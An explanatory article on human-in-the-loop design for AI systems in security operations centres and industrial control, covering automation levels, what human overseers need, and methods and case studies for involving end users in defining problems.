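# Human-in-the-loop design for AI systems that support security and operational decisions

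## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the output of an automated system takes effect. Organisations that guard networks, buildings and borders, or that run power plants, grids and airspace, use AI systems to raise alerts, rank cases and recommend actions, and they commonly put a human in the loop. How much that person can see and change varies widely. People can also shape a system earlier, when they define the problem by choosing what the system should predict or recommend, for whom, and which errors matter most. Both kinds of participation are often called "human in the loop", although a system can have one without the other.

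Most of the field evidence comes from security operations centres (SOCs), teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them.

### One alert, from log to response

Suppose an employee's account logs in at 02:40 from a country it has never connected from, and begins copying files. The login server and the file server each write a log entry, and a central platform collects these entries along with many others. If an entry is missing at this step, later steps can't recover it. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) points out that missing logs, particularly from the servers that check logins, can hide an attacker's movement from one machine to the next.

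A detector compares the login with the account's usual behaviour and computes a score. If the score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert that something may need a person's attention. The alert joins a queue, where an analyst triages it, making a first decision to dismiss, investigate or escalate it. SOCs usually divide this work by seniority. In the structure Mohsin and colleagues describe, Tier 1 analysts do the triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate and contain attacks, Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and tune the detectors, and Tier 4 staff handle policy and risk.

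On this night the Tier 1 analyst checks whether the employee is travelling, finds no record of a trip, and escalates. A Tier 2 analyst reads the file-server logs, concludes that someone has stolen the password, suspends the account and cuts the employee's laptop off from the network. Afterwards somebody records the verdict. Analysts' labels are used to tune the detection model, so a careless label can make next month's alert queue worse. Airport screening and power-plant control rooms use versions of the same chain (data, detector, alert, triage, decision, action, feedback), with different people at each step and very different amounts of time.

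If the employee had only taken the laptop on holiday, the alert would have been a false alarm, meaning one with no real threat or fault behind it. If a patient attacker had copied the files slowly enough to keep the score under the threshold, there would have been no alert, which is called a miss. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also wakes analysts for more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better detector or better data reduces both errors at once. The share of alerts that are false also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real threats or faults. Few logins are attacks, and when real cases are that rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

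Mohsin and colleagues put the share of SOC alerts that are false at up to 80 per cent, 90 per cent and up to 99 per cent in different parts of the same article, all citing other publications. None of these figures is worth quoting as a general rate for SOCs, because the share depends on the detector, the threshold, the base rate and what analysts agree to call false. For example, they have to agree on whether an alert is false when it correctly flags unusual activity by an administrator at midnight but the activity was permitted.

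### In, on and out of the loop

When the laptop is disconnected, the human is in the loop for that step if the software waits for an analyst to approve it. The human is on the loop if the software disconnects the laptop by itself while an analyst watches and can step in, and out of the loop if nobody reviews the disconnection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the same distinctions in its interim advice on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates that advice to 20 August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC describes people in the loop as approving actions before they occur.

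Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has a stricter definition in *Key terms*, under which a person in the loop reviews the inputs as well as the outputs and makes the final decision. An operations-room analyst who clicks yes on an "Isolate laptop?" prompt without opening the logs meets the British definition but not the Australian one.

Other writers use the phrase even more loosely. LASR's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)*, an article from a British laboratory for AI security research, applies it to people who inform the training data or supervise outputs, as well as those who make the final decision. Mohsin and colleagues include "Human-in-the-Loop" in the heading of one of their autonomy levels, but the analysts they describe there supervise from on the loop and intervene only in exceptional cases. *Principles into Practice*, a guide on a military ethics website, attributes much of the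 trouble to people who never specify which loop they mean. It also adds the positions "beside the loop", for a person who works in partnership with the system, and "after the loop", for a person who reviews what the system has already done.

A single SOC can have people in several of these positions at once. In one example from Mohsin and colleagues, software isolates infected machines automatically but waits for an analyst before it touches a critical server or a privileged account. If a senior analyst also reviews the week's isolations on Friday, then within one product people are out of the loop for routine isolations, in the loop for critical ones, and after the loop in the review. The label therefore applies to a particular action, not the whole system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls human oversight essential to the use of AI in cyber defence, but an organisation that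 agrees still has to decide which actions the overseer can delay or stop.

### Levels and stages of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control underwater vehicles and the vehicles' arms and sensors. It includes a scale of ten levels of automation, which later authors reworded slightly. The scale makes finer distinctions than terms such as "human in the loop", which match its levels only roughly.

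| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if the person can still undo the action |
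| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop, unless the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person | Out of the loop |

The important dividing line is between levels 5 and 6, because it determines what happens when an analyst does not respond. If the analyst is busy, unsure or asleep, the system does not act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

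A single automation level proved too coarse to describe a whole system. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, each of which can have its own level. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that carries out the user's chosen action entirely by itself (level 10) but then only suggests what the user might learn from the data (level 4). Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is one reason to choose the level for each stage separately instead of automating whatever the technology allows.

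The grid shows typical versions of three systems. The control-room recommender is software that monitors a plant or power grid and proposes adjustments. The gun detector searches security camera video for weapons.

| Stage | SOC detector | Control-room recommender | Camera-based gun detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Software collects logs | Software reads sensors | Software takes in live video |
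| Analysing it | Software scores events | Software estimates the state of the plant and where it is heading | Software classifies an object as a gun or not |
| Deciding | Analyst decides, with ranked alerts as a guide | Operator decides, with one or a few suggested actions (levels 3 and 4) | Reviewer judges the image; a guard, a manager or the police choose the response |
| Acting | Analyst acts, or software acts after approval (level 5) | Operator adjusts the plant | Guards or police go to the scene |

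The first two rows are nearly the same for all three systems and consist almost entirely of software. A person who enters at the third row sees only what the first two let through. The recommender proposes what to do, while the two detectors only flag that something is there. The gun detector poses a further problem because the people who act on its alert may be armed, may be elsewhere when it arrives, and may learn the verdict without seeing the image. A reviewer can be in the loop for deciding whether an object is a gun and still have no part in what the police do next.

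Single-number thinking survives all the same. Mohsin and colleagues define human involvement as H = 1 − A, where A is the system's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, and they set A by the formula

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T),

in which C is the complexity of the task, R its risk, T the analyst's trust in the system, and the two lambdas are weights. As a sketch of what should hold autonomy back, this is reasonable. Taken literally, it has an odd consequence: as T approaches 1 the last bracket shrinks to nothing, and autonomy becomes complete however dangerous the action. Mohsin and colleagues build T from explainability, past performance and low uncertainty, so perfect trust is an extreme case, but the direction holds short of the extreme as well. The first equation is the more doubtful of the two, I think it is fair to say on the four-stage view, since automatic log collection takes nothing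 away from an analyst's authority over the laptop.

Which stage a designer automates has measurable effects. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*

A 1999 experiment compared several levels of automation in a control task that changed as the operator worked. Operators benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while everything ran normally. When the automation failed, this arrangement made it harder for them to recover. One laboratory task can't establish what would happen in a security operations center or a power grid, but it gives a reason to judge a design by how it performs during failures as well as in normal operation.

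### What an overseer needs

A person can occupy the right box on the grid and still contribute nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Under this definition, presence alone is not enough, and oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper's framework, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, lists preconditions for monitoring and for intervening that can be applied to the 02:40 alert.

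The analyst needs to know the facts of the case, namely the travel record, the state of the laptop and the file-server logs, early enough to act on them. Monitoring is worse when such cues are hidden, late or scattered across several tools. The analyst must then notice the relevant cue and read it correctly to tell a right output from a wrong one. Training, clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on how past cases turned out all help with this. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes it harder.

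An analyst who notices an error also needs the authority, knowledge, time and motivation to act on it. An analyst without permission to suspend the account can do little more than write a ticket, and one who has permission but doesn't know how to isolate a server safely is not much better off. Time matters because the attacker is copying files while the analyst reads, and because no analyst can realistically carry out an hour-long intervention forty times a night. Gaube and colleagues count willingness to act, including a sense of responsibility, among the preconditions, and note that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A SOC that grades its analysts on alerts closed per shift therefore weakens human oversight, regardless of how the interface is designed.

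How much an organisation should expect from human oversight also depends on what it wants the overseer to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the system fails, catching its errors and, hardest of all, performing better with the system than either would alone. Their framework is conceptual. They tried it out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and in the hiring case they found that two designated overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. This is useful evidence that the template exposes gaps on paper, but it does not show that the template reduces harm. Their most serious warning is about overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

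*CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports that analysts often ignore much of what their automated systems present to them, and proposes "AI-in-the-loop" as the answer. The usual phrase, "human-in-the-loop", suggests a machine process with a place for a person. Reversing it can lead designers to start from the analyst's work and look for places where AI would improve it. CSIRO's researchers propose three modes: automation for routine alerts, augmentation to speed up an expert's decision, and joint exploration of complex or novel threats. The new phrase does not guarantee human control, since the first mode removes the analyst from routine decisions altogether.

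### Two points of entry

The problem definition is a set of choices people make before the system raises any alert. For example, they may decide that a detector should look for unusual logins, that its alerts should go to Tier 1 analysts, and that missing a theft is worse than making a needless phone call. These choices determine much of what the overseer can later see and do.

Stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the system, can contribute at that point. They include end users, whose work the system is meant to support, even if it hasn't been built yet. Analysts can explain which odd logins are harmless and what they check before they believe an alert. Managers control staffing, and therefore how many alerts anyone will read. Maintainers can tell the designers which logs exist and which are unreliable. The people whom the decisions affect, such as an employee whose account is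 frozen or a pupil whom guards stop over a supposed gun, know best what harm a false alarm does.

Once the system is running, the end user on duty becomes the operator, who receives the output and decides or acts on it. Managers set the operator's authority and workload. Maintainers watch for faults that no single alert reveals, such as a detector that slowly gets worse. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of individual outputs. Affected people are mostly absent at this stage, unless someone telephones them or they complain. In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to settle some of these roles before they deploy AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists them: who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

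Banks (2026) goes further in *Humans-around-the-loop*, arguing that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among professional users, developers and affected people more than on how a single operator interacts with a screen. The essay offers no measurements, but its argument fits the chain above. The Tier 1 analyst needed a travel record, a colleague and a detector that someone else had tuned to decide sensibly whether to dismiss or escalate the alert.

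Designers often involve people only after the AI has finished its analysis. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* discusses a group of studies in which the AI did the whole analysis and left users to accept or reject a recommendation. None of those studies had investigated what users wanted. The researchers had assumed that people would want a recommendation at the end of an automatic analysis, and had designed the user's role around that assumption.

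## How end users take part in defining the problem

A team that never discusses its problem definition accepts whatever definition its data and its vendor's default settings imply. End users can change the definition while changes are still easy to make. Drawing out what they know takes some method, though, because they have never had to put much of it into words.

### Six choices and where they turn up later

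Users are well placed to judge whether a job needs AI at all, because they know what already works. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises checking first whether an established capability meets the need. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight partner agencies for organisations that run operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical processes such as power generation.

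Security staff can be just as sceptical. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners about handwritten detection rules and machine learning (ML), in which software learns patterns from data. One saw no need for ML to detect tampering with an application's header. Another estimated that rules handle over 90 per cent of detection and ML the rest. But rules are not always easier for analysts to work with. One manager described staff searching for a rule's author to ask what the rule was supposed to mean.

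What counts as a threat depends on who uses the network. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a university SOC where an AI assistant drafted verdicts on alerts. The assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 came from one rule, which fires when a device uses a default address of Cloudflare's tunnelling service. The service makes a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools contained that information. The same traffic on a bank's network might well deserve an investigation.

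The team must also choose the unit of decision, which is what an analyst judges in a single alert. It could be one login, one user's activity over an evening or a whole suspected attack. According to *Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (2026), tools typically present discrete events, so analysts have to reconstruct the attack themselves from system logs, network traces and audit records. In the 02:40 case, a detector that flags each event separately could send the strange login to one analyst and the file copying to another, and each might reasonably dismiss the alert. Grouping the events avoids this, but a bad grouping can hide a serious event among trivial ones. The unit also changes what later statistics mean, since the share of false alarms among events can differ greatly from the share among incidents.

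Users have views on which errors do the most harm, and these may surprise the people paying for the system. Mink and colleagues' participants would reject a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they were more tolerant of misses because every tool misses something and a second tool may catch it. That reasoning is sensible where several detectors overlap but weak for a school that relies on one gun detector. The balance the team chooses between false alarms and misses will later determine the threshold, and therefore how many alerts each shift receives.

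The team also needs to decide what information must accompany an alert. One manager in the same interviews compared ML output to a car's "check engine light", which leaves the driver to work out what is wrong and what to do. If the team decides at the outset that every account alert must include the employee's travel record, the developers can arrange access to the travel system. If nobody raises this need until after launch, the analyst will have to look up trips by hand.

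Finally, any advice that comes with an alert has to match the authority of the person who acts on it. Another manager told Mink and colleagues that a tool's suggestions could also conflict with the SOC's existing playbooks, which are sets of predefined responses that its leadership regularly reviews.

### Watching the work, and doing it

The most direct way to learn what users need is to watch them work. A researcher sits beside an analyst, notes which tools the analyst opens and in what order, asks why, and afterwards writes out the workflow, including its delays and workarounds. In participant observation, the researcher also does the analyst's job.

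In a study by Banstola and colleagues, two doctoral students trained as Tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts over about fourteen months. They found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one system to the next, from a reputation service to the log platform, then to a tool that matches network addresses to devices, and then to a directory of device owners. Judging whether an alert was real took a small fraction of the time. The researchers therefore built an assistant that gathered the evidence and drafted the report, and left the verdict to the analyst. A team that had seen only the ticket records, where the verdict stands out most, might well have automated the verdict instead.

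*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of fieldwork, conducted entirely online, in the SOC of a multinational company. The 18 participants included the SOC director and members of neighbouring security teams. During the first month, two researchers mostly watched over video calls and shared screens, helped by an insider who vouched for them. Analysts then walked them through tasks, and the researchers tried the tasks themselves and noted where they got stuck. This work produced a short table of roles, tasks and difficulties. One entry concerned the queries analysts write to search the company's logs. The security vendor had already released an AI query builder, but it could not access important company logs and produced little beyond what the online documentation offered.

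Cognitive task analysis is a more structured way to try to draw out how experts decide, including steps they no longer notice themselves taking. Typically, an interviewer takes an expert through a real case and stops at each decision to ask what they noticed, what they expected to see, what else they considered and where a novice would go wrong. For *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness*, D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues (2005) interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organisations in the US Department of Defense and industry, and set out the results as workflows and tables of attributes. A follow-up paper, *The real work of computer network defense analysts* (D'Amico and Whitley, 2008), lists what such an analysis collects: goals, tasks, types of decision, the data behind each decision, mental demands, tools and the biggest challenges. For *A multi-phase network situational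 awareness cognitive task analysis*, Erbacher, Frincke and colleagues (2010) also consulted managers and produced a task-flow diagram.

For the 02:40 alert, one row of such a table might read: "Decision: is this login plausible? Data: travel record, past logins. Difficulty: travel records sit in another department's system." A developer can turn that row directly into a requirement. But the method describes the work as people do it now, so it can preserve habits that exist only because the old tools were bad.

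### The QRadar Advisor case

IBM's QRadar Advisor with Watson shows what can happen when a team does this research late. QRadar collects an organisation's security logs and groups suspicious events into what IBM calls offenses. Advisor was an add-on that combined an offense with threat information from the web and displayed everything as a knowledge graph, a diagram with computers, users, files, websites and attackers as points and the connections between them as lines. The graph of a serious incident could have hundreds of points.

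Rogers (2019), in *Bringing the Security Analyst into the Loop*, describes how a small design team joined the product in spring 2018, about 18 months after its launch, hoping to get more people to use it. Phone calls with clients had taught the team little about how analysts worked. Researchers therefore shadowed six analysts, spending three days in the SOC of a company that provides security services to more than 500 customers and one day with a distributor whose security team had ten people.

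Buyers loved the graph. Security leaders called it "cool", "complex" and "impressive", and one liked the idea of putting it on a screen for senior management because "it looks like the Internet". Analysts with little experience of the product saw a "big spider web". They wanted to know whether a machine inside the network had connected to the suspicious address or something had blocked the connection. They also wanted to know which machine it was, whether it mattered as much as, say, the chief financial officer's laptop, whether anyone had run the malicious file, and whether the attack was still spreading. Very few of the analysts the team met could answer these questions from the graph, which did not clearly mark where the attack had entered, which machines were inside the network or which connections had failed.

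The researchers also found that analysts wanted to establish what had happened. They saw the graph, with its many possible connections, as a tool for threat hunters who had time to explore. In terms of the six choices, IBM had built for the wrong user and put the wrong information beside the alert.

A three-day internal workshop turned the findings into goals for the next release. One goal was for Tier 1 analysts to see what happened in a potential incident and complete triage more efficiently. Designers tried several concepts, got comments on them from five analysts recruited from outside, and discussed the final concept with eight leaders and analysts from five client organisations. The new diagram has four lanes that run from the source of the incident to the threat. It groups related items into clusters that the analyst can expand, and it marks the connections that security devices blocked.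 Some leaders asked to keep both diagrams, but the team dropped the old one, even though it had been a core feature and many potential customers had found it the most exciting part of the product.

The evidence from this case is limited. Rogers worked for IBM Security and wrote before the planned release in early 2020, so the evidence is what users said about a design, with no figures on whether they triaged faster or used Advisor more. Rogers states the workshop goal three times but includes the number ("five times more efficiently") only once. The researchers had also traced the low usage to several causes, including clients' often outdated maps of their own networks, which the team judged out of scope. The case does show that buyers and users of the same screen can want quite different things from it, and that a few days in the users' workplace were enough to find this out.

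### Comic strips for people who don't build models

Unlike analysts, many stakeholders cannot read a technical diagram, and developers may conclude that these people have nothing useful to add about a model's target or its data. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, tested that assumption outside security by studying an algorithm that a US county had used for more than two years to rank homeless people for scarce housing.

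Their method, AI lifecycle comicboarding, uses eight short comic strips. Each covers one part of the system's design: problem formulation, task definition, data, model definition, training, testing, deployment and feedback. A session runs as follows:

1. The first panels of a strip set up a design choice, such as what the model should predict.
2. The next panel is blank, with an open question, and the participant suggests an answer.
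3. The researcher shows a few anonymous answers from earlier participants, including people in other roles, and asks for a response.
4. The last panel reveals what the county actually chose, and the participant criticises it.

The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and twelve people who were or had been homeless. Sessions were one-to-one, so that a homeless person did not have to disagree with a county worker face to face. They lasted 108 minutes on average.

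The most useful comments were about the proxies, the measurable events that stood in for what the county cared about. To estimate how much harm a person would suffer without housing, the model predicted whether, within twelve months, they would have more than four emergency-room visits, a stay in a mental health ward paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance), or a jail booking. One service provider observed that these events measure cost to powerful institutions more than harm to the person. A formerly homeless participant thought the county was prioritizing people who cause trouble for others over those who suffer quietly. Both comments questioned how the county had defined the problem, and neither required knowledge of statistics, though some county staff had doubted that people without AI expertise could give any useful feedback on the system.

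The method should also work for security, although Kuo and colleagues did not try it there. A school considering a gun detector could show pupils and guards a comic strip in which the camera flags a boy with a dark object in his hand, then ask them to fill in a blank panel with what should happen next. The guards might say they need to see the image before they approach him, and the pupils might have views on who else should see it.

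### Trying prototypes on real cases

Users often discover what they need only when a prototype fails to provide it. Real cases reveal these needs better than invented ones because users can compare the output with what they know happened. A careful trial would include routine cases, dramatic cases, and incidents that the existing tools missed, and would hide the outcome until the user had decided.

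Hahn and colleagues' first query builder used examples from the vendor's website and one that the researchers had written from an investigation of repeated login failures. It gave poor results for requests that could not draw on the researchers' example. The tool also had no proper place to paste the relevant log, so it filled in generic or invented values. Analysts complained that it disrupted their work. The researchers added a separate window for logs and asked analysts for examples from their own investigations, which were slow to arrive because the analysts were busy. The collection grew only after the SOC director told them to contribute. Analysts then reported using the tool more often, although Hahn and colleagues give no usage counts. User involvement takes working time, and in this SOC a manager had to make that time available.

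A second tool, for finding machines that had stopped reporting to the security platform, needed automatic access to internal data to be useful. The researchers' proposal to the company's AI governance team, a stakeholder the original plan had not fully covered, did not include that access. Further discussions produced no approval, and analysts kept entering the tool's data by hand. A third tool drafted reports on the root causes of incidents. Analysts tried it on real incidents over several rounds, thinking aloud as they worked, and the researchers revised it after each round. Past material was scarce because the company wrote formal root-cause reports only for severe or escalated incidents. A team that plans to test on past cases should first check that records of them exist.

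The assistant at the university SOC is the clearest example of a need that observation alone did not reveal. Its first version reported lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup manually. In their own reports, analysts always attached screenshots from the original services, yet the researchers left these out of the prototype even after working as analysts for about ten months. A language model can invent lookup results in text, but separate software captured the screenshots from the services' own pages. Analysts ran three tickets through the assistant in the four weeks before the researchers added screenshots and 105 in the nine weeks after. Banstola and colleagues saw the largest shift in adoption when they added screenshots. They also compared how much of each draft analysts reused before and after the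 change, but they treat this comparison as descriptive because only three tickets predated the change.

*Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) proposes a formal comparison in which the same analyst performs matched tasks with hand-written queries, with fixed templates, with unrestricted AI, and with AI whose queries pass through a control layer. The participants should include junior analysts, senior threat hunters, the engineers who maintain detectors and platforms, and managers. Junior analysts may value guidance, while hunters may value flexibility and good evidence, and managers cost control and an audit trail. A supervised pilot in real work would come before limited live use. This plan for future studies has no results yet, but its range of participants guards against the common shortcut of asking only the most enthusiastic expert.

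### A generator assessment, line by line

CISA's OT guidance includes a fictional example of an organisation assessing whether to use AI to predict failures of an industrial generator.

| Part | Content | Who can supply the detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem statement | Generator failures cause high downtime and maintenance costs | Owners know the costs; maintenance staff know which faults cause them |
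| Goal | Detect potential failures 30 days ahead | Maintenance and operations staff |
| Risk | Wrong predictions could lead to premature replacement | Maintenance staff |
| Stakeholders | Operations team that schedules maintenance; maintenance personnel who repair and replace; equipment owners who bear downtime and costs | Management |
| Functional requirements | Access to past sensor readings and maintenance records; ability to process large datasets in near-real time; reliable failure detection | Maintenance staff for the records; engineers for the processing |
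| Safety and security requirements | Protection of the data, with a log of access and changes; no more than 80% of network bandwidth; rare erroneous alarms, with context, that staff can act on without fatigue | Network engineers for the first two; maintenance and operations staff for the alarms |
| Success metrics | 25% less downtime; 15% lower maintenance costs; 10% better overall equipment effectiveness | Owners and managers |

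A manager with a spreadsheet could have written the problem statement and the success metrics. Three other lines need people who know the machines.

End users can help decide whether 30 days' notice of a bearing failure is the right goal. If a replacement bearing takes six weeks to arrive, 30 days is too short. If the part is in stock and the job takes a day, a system that gives one week's notice with far fewer false alarms may be better. Maintenance staff know the delivery and repair times, and the operations team knows when it can take a generator out of service.

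The required maintenance records can be hard to interpret. "Bearing replaced" may mean that the bearing failed, that it was due for replacement, or that the crew had the casing open anyway. A model that treats all three as failures will partly learn to predict when maintenance is scheduled. Only the people who did the work, or who know how colleagues fill in the forms, can tell these entries apart. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA makes the general point that operators' expertise is necessary for building good datasets, and notes that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture.

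The remaining line, "Erroneous alarms are rare", is sensible, but nobody can test it as written. Suppose the organisation has 40 generators, checks each one daily and expects four real faults a year. That makes 14,600 checks a year, so even a 1 per cent error rate would produce 146 erroneous alarms. The maintenance crew might say that it can spare two extra inspections a month, or 24 a year. If four of those go to real faults, 20 remain for erroneous alarms, or about one for every 730 checks. Five in six inspections would still find nothing wrong, and the crew has to say whether it would take the alarms seriously at that rate.

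With these invented but plausible figures, a testable requirement could read:

> On five years of past data from all 40 generators, none of it seen by the model, the system raises no more than 20 false alarms in any twelve months and flags at least 18 of the 20 recorded failures at least 30 days ahead. An alarm is false if the records show no fault in the named component within the next 60 days. Repeated alarms about the same fault count once. Each alarm names the component and shows the readings that triggered the alarm and the last work done on that component.

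The requirement to detect failures matters because a system that never raises an alarm would meet the limit on erroneous alarms. A technician also needs to help define "erroneous", because if the crew replaced the component during those 60 days, the records cannot show whether it would have failed. With only 20 failures to test on, a system that catches 18 could have a true detection rate anywhere between roughly 68 and 99 per cent. After launch, the crew would have to record what it finds at every inspection, or the count of erroneous alarms would be unreliable.

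The assessment's risk line covers premature replacement caused by a false alarm, but not a missed failure, in which a generator breaks down without warning after everyone has come to rely on the system. The assessment also doesn't specify who decides what to do when an alarm arrives. The operations team schedules maintenance and the maintenance team carries it out, so each could reasonably wait for the other to act.

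One way to close such gaps is to assign every question to a named role. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a responsibility matrix and interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities. The framework starts with the system's value proposition, before any data work, partly in response to earlier research that found existing tools often treat end users as an afterthought. Kim and colleagues have tried it on a document-tagging tool and a housing allocation tool, and they describe the evidence for its usefulness as early.

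### What practitioners ask for

A project can start with a list of what security practitioners have told researchers they want. A low rate of false alarms is near the top. Mink and colleagues' participants also generally wanted ML to run alongside rules, and six of the 18 said that nobody should use ML on its own. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) conclude in *99% False Positives*, a study of SOC analysts, that future tools should produce interpretable and meaningful alarms that allow a prompt reaction.

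Participants' answers about explanations were more mixed. Mink and colleagues showed them four kinds: the features that mattered most to the classification, a confidence score, similar past examples, and the relevant history of the file or address. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 participants expected each kind to help. Ten wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to use them to understand the security event itself. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event, and participants disagreed about the score's value. One manager wanted a policy under which analysts manually investigate anything below 70 per cent certainty, while a researcher said that in security "you don't want to be 72% confident". Some feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

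The 24 practitioners in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) also found confidence alone "helpful but insufficient". They preferred layered explanations that start short and offer more detail on request, and they praised counterfactuals, which show what would have had to change for the system to reach a different verdict. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, adds that explanations help most inside the tools analysts already use, and that many fail because their format does not match operational security concepts. An analyst can do more with "this account has never logged in from this country" than with a chart of feature weights.

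Practitioners also have views on how much the system should do by itself. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Autonomy*, interviewed 27 security experts, most of them senior managers. The experts were happy to give AI large volumes of monitoring data, but wanted people to keep crisis communication and decisions that depend on knowing the organisation. They judged automatic responses by how far the damage from a mistake could spread and whether someone could reverse it. If an attack would do serious damage and the response was easy to undo, many would let the system act too quickly and repair the mistake afterwards. They were more willing to trust a tool that showed how it reached its result and always gave the same answer to the same input. The second requirement is hard for language models to meet, because developers usually build some randomness into their output.

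These lists are biased towards people who don't handle alerts themselves. Only two of Mink and colleagues' 18 participants were security analysts, while seven were in management, and 16 of Roch and colleagues' 27 were chief information security officers. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found inherent disagreements between SOC managers and their analysts about what was wrong in the SOC, and judged that these could threaten its effectiveness if left unaddressed.

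## What early involvement has been shown to change

Involving users early plausibly produces better AI systems, and many people who build or study these systems believe it does, but they are more confident than the evidence warrants. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and case studies, which can show how a project went wrong but not how often early user involvement would have prevented the failure. Measuring that would require comparing similar systems built with and without it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI in security or operations.

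### What builders blame

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND asked people who build AI why projects fail. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* draws on 65 interviews with data scientists and engineers, all with at least five years' experience building models, according to the technology news site TechSpot. The cause they named first was a misunderstanding about which problem the AI was supposed to solve. RAND therefore advises leaders to make sure technical staff understand a project's purpose and setting, and to be ready to keep each team on one problem for at least a year.

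That supports early contact between developers and the people who know the work. But all 65 interviewees were builders, and a developer can report that the team solved the wrong problem without knowing what the operators thought of the result or whether anyone had asked them. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* adds that most of the interviewees were engineers without a managerial role, which may have biased the findings towards blaming leaders. Interviews about failure also can't show that misunderstandings are rarer in projects that succeed. They can't produce a failure rate either, so TechSpot's figure that 80 per cent of AI projects fail must come from another source.

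### One team, two projects

Fieldwork gets closer to causes because researchers watch events instead of hearing about them afterwards. *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes three researchers who followed software developers at a multinational fashion company from October 2019 to December 2023. They concentrated on two projects by the same team. The team's tool for distributing products to stores succeeded, but its later tool for optimising "retail productivity", the ratio of a store's sales to its payroll costs, failed. Inexperience doesn't explain the failure, because the same team had already succeeded with the first tool.

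In both projects, the developers had no authority over the experts and depended on their cooperation. For the distribution tool, they needed about ten allocation specialists, who all reported to one boss, considered allocation central to their job and did it similarly. For the productivity tool, they dealt with nearly 200 store managers, who had different bosses, customers and staff and often saw the ratio as peripheral to running a shop. The researchers concluded that these differences determined how much the developers could learn, and therefore whether they could design a useful tool.

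This is a better comparison than most, but the second project was also harder. The stores differed so much that no single tool might have worked for them all, however well its developers consulted the managers, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The researchers suggest that the team could have started with the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores, which is useful advice under either explanation. Developers of a triage tool for one SOC can consult a small, reachable group of experts whose main work is triage. A company that wants to sell one gun detector to 200 schools is closer to the productivity team's position, and might do well to begin with a few similar schools.

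### Managers and analysts describe different SOCs

Developers who reach the right organisation can still ask the wrong people in it. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers and calculated the share of each group's respondents who reported a given problem.

| Problem in their SOC | Analysts | Managers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |
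| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
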